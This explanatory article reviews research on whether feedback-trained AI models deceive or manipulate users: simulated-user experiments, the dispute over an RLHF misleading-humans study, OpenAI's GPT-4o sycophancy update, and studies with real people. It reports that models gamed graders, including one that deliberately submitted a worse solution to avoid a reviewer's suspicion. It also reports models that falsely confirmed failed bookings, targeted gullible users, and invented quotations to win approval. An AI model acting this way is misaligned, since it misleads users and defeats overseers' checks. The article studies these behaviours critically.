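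Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a plainer conflict. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was trying to avoid a reviewer's suspicion, so raising the score can't have been its only concern.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. This behaviour was clearly aimed at the grader. METR did not examine whether the model would also put the grader's arbitrary preferences above a user's, which is what the contrastive method was designed to measure.

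## Evidence on whether trained models change what users believe and feel

The o3 checkpoints deferred to graders that were programs. When the user does the grading, an assistant can earn a better rating by changing what she believes or how she feels. The evidence on whether trained models do this comes from experiments with simulated users, studies with real people and a public incident at OpenAI. Each finding must be weighed against the simpler explanation that the model has learned to prefer agreeable text, without any aim of influencing the reader. A model that had such an aim would behave differently only when agreeable text fails to please, as with a traveller who has read the booking tool's log and would resent a false confirmation.

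### Training on simulated users

The booking assistant comes from an early controlled test of this incentive. Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and repeated a loop:

1. The current model talks with a large number of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the assistant's messages. The researchers keep the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
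3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes answers like the thumbs-up examples more likely and answers like the thumbs-down examples less likely.
4. The updated model replaces the old one, and the loop starts again. It ends when ratings stop rising.

An unmodified copy of the same Llama model simulated the users in three of the four settings. GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the action-advice setting, where the Llama model wasn't realistic enough. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening situations.

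| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | Replies that didn't admit a failed booking | To report success, to carry on as if the tool had not failed, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The later conversation, which users enjoyed more if they had taken the step | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
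| Political questions | Agreement with the opinion that the question implied | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The original model had behaved well in most of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of the loop and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

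In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could identify the exploitable users by other cues.

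Some invented ratings show why targeting pays. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 0.9 and ordinary advice 0.2, and the rest rate encouragement 0.1 and ordinary advice 0.8. With 2% exploitable users, ordinary advice for everyone averages 0.788 and encouragement for everyone 0.116. A model that treats the two groups differently averages

$$0.02\times 0.9 + 0.98\times 0.8 = 0.802$$

Manipulating the 2% of users who are exploitable earns only 0.014 more reward than ordinary advice, but training still favors it because the model loses no reward from the other 98%. The harm is also hard to find. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model.

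Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little. Scores on safety benchmarks improved anyway, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to read each conversation before training and remove those it judged harmful. The researchers varied its instructions, had it score harm from 1 to 5, and in one version used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage travellers from booking, for example by asking whether they really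 wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter was worse at recognising this tactic. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most overt cases, yet the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed.

All of these users were language models following instructions about what to like. The researchers call the action-advice setup unrealistic, and they did not test real users because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would give such ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can find and exploit a weakness in its feedback, but it does not estimate how common such weaknesses are.

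It is also weak evidence about the model's goal. A preference for agreeable text explains the therapy and political results well, provided the model can tell from the prompt what would count as agreeing. That preference doesn't explain why the model tried to talk travellers out of a trip, since a doubtful remark about the weather is not agreeable. But a habit of raising doubts after a booking error would produce that behaviour, and training would reinforce the habit whether or not the model had any aim concerning the traveller's wishes. Targeting requires the model to use information about the user, and a habit that is triggered only in certain situations can do that too.

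The researchers also gave one trained model a hidden space to reason in before answering. There it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to deceive users for that reason. It rarely expressed explicitly harmful motives. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model seemed to find arguments for whatever training had rewarded, even when it had to misread the situation to do so. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

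### Human evaluators and the dispute over one experiment

For evidence with real people, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), published at about the same time. The study tested whether models trained on a stand-in for human feedback become better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

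Rewards during training came from automated measures, not from people rating answers. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, a solution earned reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 computer science or engineering students judged answers the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

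| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

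Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reading task offered two choices, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow. In one example, its program passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

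Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. They examined the original code and found that, in the reading task, the program had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's judgement, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so it could earn more reward only by sounding convincing. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

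Chandna and colleagues then gave a newer model and the general reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and so did the reward. When they reintroduced the missing information problem with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They therefore think the original effect was fragile. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

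Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. By this defence, the experiment is an extreme case of raters seeing only part of what happened, rather than a sample of normal practice. The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that in a task with checkable answers, giving the model and its grader the relevant facts can make correct answers the easier way to earn reward.

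These evaluators had no opinion for the model to agree with, so a preference for text that looks well supported is the simpler explanation. It fully accounts for the reading results, since the reward model responded only to the argument it was given. A habit of writing code that handles easy cases is enough to explain the programming result. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. That would be unsurprising if their models had no deceptive intent, but a detector can also fail for many other reasons.

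### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o exposed real users to a similar problem. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company blamed a combination of changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

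The update had passed through several checks before release:

- Offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- Safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers used the model themselves. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.
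- In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, despite testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Its live tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the final check measured much the same user judgement that training had already rewarded. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned about losing an independent check in this way.

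The company monitored usage over the weekend after the release, and on Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

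A preference for agreeable text explains the GPT-4o episode as well as a goal about users would. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal raised the reward for agreeable answers, and the model gave more of them. Nobody reported a case in which GPT-4o gave up agreeable wording because a different answer would have left someone more content. OpenAI did see cases in which stored memories of a user made sycophancy worse, which resembles the targeting of simulated users, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Whatever its motive, a model that remembers a user has more information about what that user would find agreeable.

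### How sycophancy affects real people

Experiments with real users usually compare versions of an assistant that researchers have instructed to be more or less sycophantic. These experiments can show how people respond to sycophancy and whether they rate it highly, but not why a trained model is sycophantic, because the instructions produce the difference between versions. A preference for agreeable text is therefore always enough to explain the model's behavior in them.

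Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human respondents. When Reddit readers had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and advice columnists, so the comparison probably reflects American norms.

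They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read a description of a conflict, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the sycophantic version, compared with the non-sycophantic one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
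|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. These answers measure an intention after a single session, so they are weaker evidence of dependence than the paper's title suggests. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be how it changed people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later reported three experiments in *Science*, with 2,405 people in total, in which even one interaction made participants less willing to take responsibility.

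The higher quality ratings matter most for training. If users rate an answer higher because it tells them they were right, a reward model trained on those ratings will favour such answers, as Shapira and colleagues predict.

### More sycophancy does not always please more

Two later studies suggest that the appeal of sycophancy levels off, so training on ratings may not keep increasing it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, one told to prioritise accuracy, one to agree gently, one to agree strongly, and one given no instructions beyond the task. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, and in the other, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written.

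People who discussed policy were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. The adjusted difference in satisfaction was 0.64 points (95% CI 0.39 to 0.90). The two versions told to agree did not score significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

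The effects on what people thought and wrote were smaller. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% with the default, though the overall test for this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The emails' scores, assigned by a language model, improved by about the same amount with every version.

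The accuracy-first version may have been less popular because it disagreed, because its tone was colder, or both. Naveed and Fain didn't separate these two effects. They measured accuracy on test questions but satisfaction in conversations, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. All participants were in the United States, and the conversations were short.

In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the comparison was with using no AI at all, which Cheng and colleagues had not tested. The researchers had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with instructions to be more sycophantic. The effect on their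 choices comes from

$$\text{Choice}_i=\alpha+\beta_0\,\text{Up}_i+\beta_1\,T_i\,\text{Up}_i+\beta_2\,T_i\,\text{Down}_i+\epsilon_i$$

where $\text{Up}_i$ and $\text{Down}_i$ are 1 if participant $i$ leaned that way and 0 otherwise, $T_i$ is 1 if she talked to the chatbot, and $\epsilon_i$ covers everything else. The constant $\alpha$ is the average choice of people who leaned down and decided alone, and $\beta_0$ is how much higher the others chose. If $\beta_1-\beta_2$ is positive, the chatbot pushed the two groups apart, and if it is negative, it brought them together.

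Without a chatbot, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103, which narrowed the gap by 0.216, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed even though the chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Its users' errors on tasks with correct answers were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

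Sycophancy still made the chatbot less helpful than it could have been. The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and narrowed the gap by only 0.033, which is not distinguishable from zero. It tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary version but made people more certain of their choices, a combination that an assistant trained on satisfaction could exploit. The share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than flattery did, so the content of agreeable advice seems to matter more than its tone.

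Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less willing to use it again in a choice that affected their next task. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that people like best. This fits the finding that GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing in ratings from instructions to agree more. Together, these results suggest that training on average ratings would push a blunt assistant towards today's level of sycophancy but not much beyond it. However, an average can hide a minority who would reward more sycophancy, and the simulated therapy experiment was about such a minority.

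Personal problems may differ from investment decisions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI ended up nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic version over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. These findings come closer to showing dependence than a stated intention to return after one chat does, although people can also return to something that helps them.

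### Whether people notice and regret it

People can recognise strong sycophancy when asked. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than a less sycophantic one. The difference was almost as large for uncritical agreement alone, but only 0.46 standard deviations for excitement. People may still not correct for sycophancy when they use an ordinary assistant, because nobody asks them to look for it.

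There is less evidence about regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude across conversations with different signs of disempowerment, meaning that the assistant may have distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions received a lower share of thumbs-up ratings, which the paper attributes to the regret users often expressed in those conversations. Only a minority of users give ratings, and users can regret only harm they have discovered.

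*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' comments about ChatGPT. A few users lost motivation and doubted their own work when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. Others said that validation had improved their mental health. These comments can't show how common either experience is, but they suggest that the same agreeable text can help one person and leave another worse off.

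The clearest measured change is in the shopping experiment, where participants rated the adviser trained on immediate ratings much lower once they knew what they had bought. In a quarrel with a friend, though, the user may never learn that the assistant was wrong to take her side.

### Current measurements and developers' policies

The benchmark results for GPT-5.4-mini are recent evidence of how a model behaves by default. The percentages show how often the model behaved as described. The last row shows the difference in satisfaction from the accuracy-first version on the five-point scale.

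| Measure | Told to put accuracy first | Default | Told to agree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer that matches the user's stated view on research questions | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a personal situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Tells each side of the same conflict that it was not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives the correct answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
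| Satisfaction in policy discussions | 0 | +0.64 | +0.52 |

On ordinary knowledge questions that included no user opinion, all versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. The default version therefore loses accuracy under pressure because it goes along with the user, since it does about as well as the others without that pressure. Naveed and Fain also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. When the user said they really liked the work, the default model's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When the user said they really disliked it, the feedback was more positive in 2.2%.

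The model became more critical when the user was critical, so a fixed habit of cheerful text can't explain the last pair of figures. Separating a preference for agreement from an aim to satisfy would require a user who likes her poem but wants harsh criticism of it. The measures also didn't all change together. The model accepted the user's framing in 71.6% of replies when instructed to agree strongly and 58.8% when instructed to agree gently, but it validated the user about 94% of the time under both instructions, and its response to "I really like" was nearly the same. This looks more like separate habits than one goal of pleasing people, although instructions in a prompt are only indirect evidence about what training produced.

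Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies, using 60 standard opening messages. Its level of sycophancy was typical, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic. They had another language model count the supporting and opposing considerations in the first reply only, so the comparison would not detect a model that gives way after several challenges.

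Developers' stated policies now treat user satisfaction as evidence to interpret. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. It pointed to its Model Spec, a public document on intended behaviour that discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities and ways to give feedback that directly changes their own conversations. Users could then ask for blunt answers, but they could also ask for flattery. Other developers differ in how far they trust user feedback. Meta's character team keeps predicted thumbs-ups out of the main reward, while Cursor trains directly on its users' responses, though its users can soon tell when code doesn't work.

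OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily would detect the harms that users eventually notice, such as a false confirmation or a bad purchase. It would be much less likely to detect an assistant that repeatedly takes a user's side against her friends. People who discussed their dilemmas with a sycophantic AI kept wanting to talk to it, and a developer measuring their long-term satisfaction could well have counted that as success.
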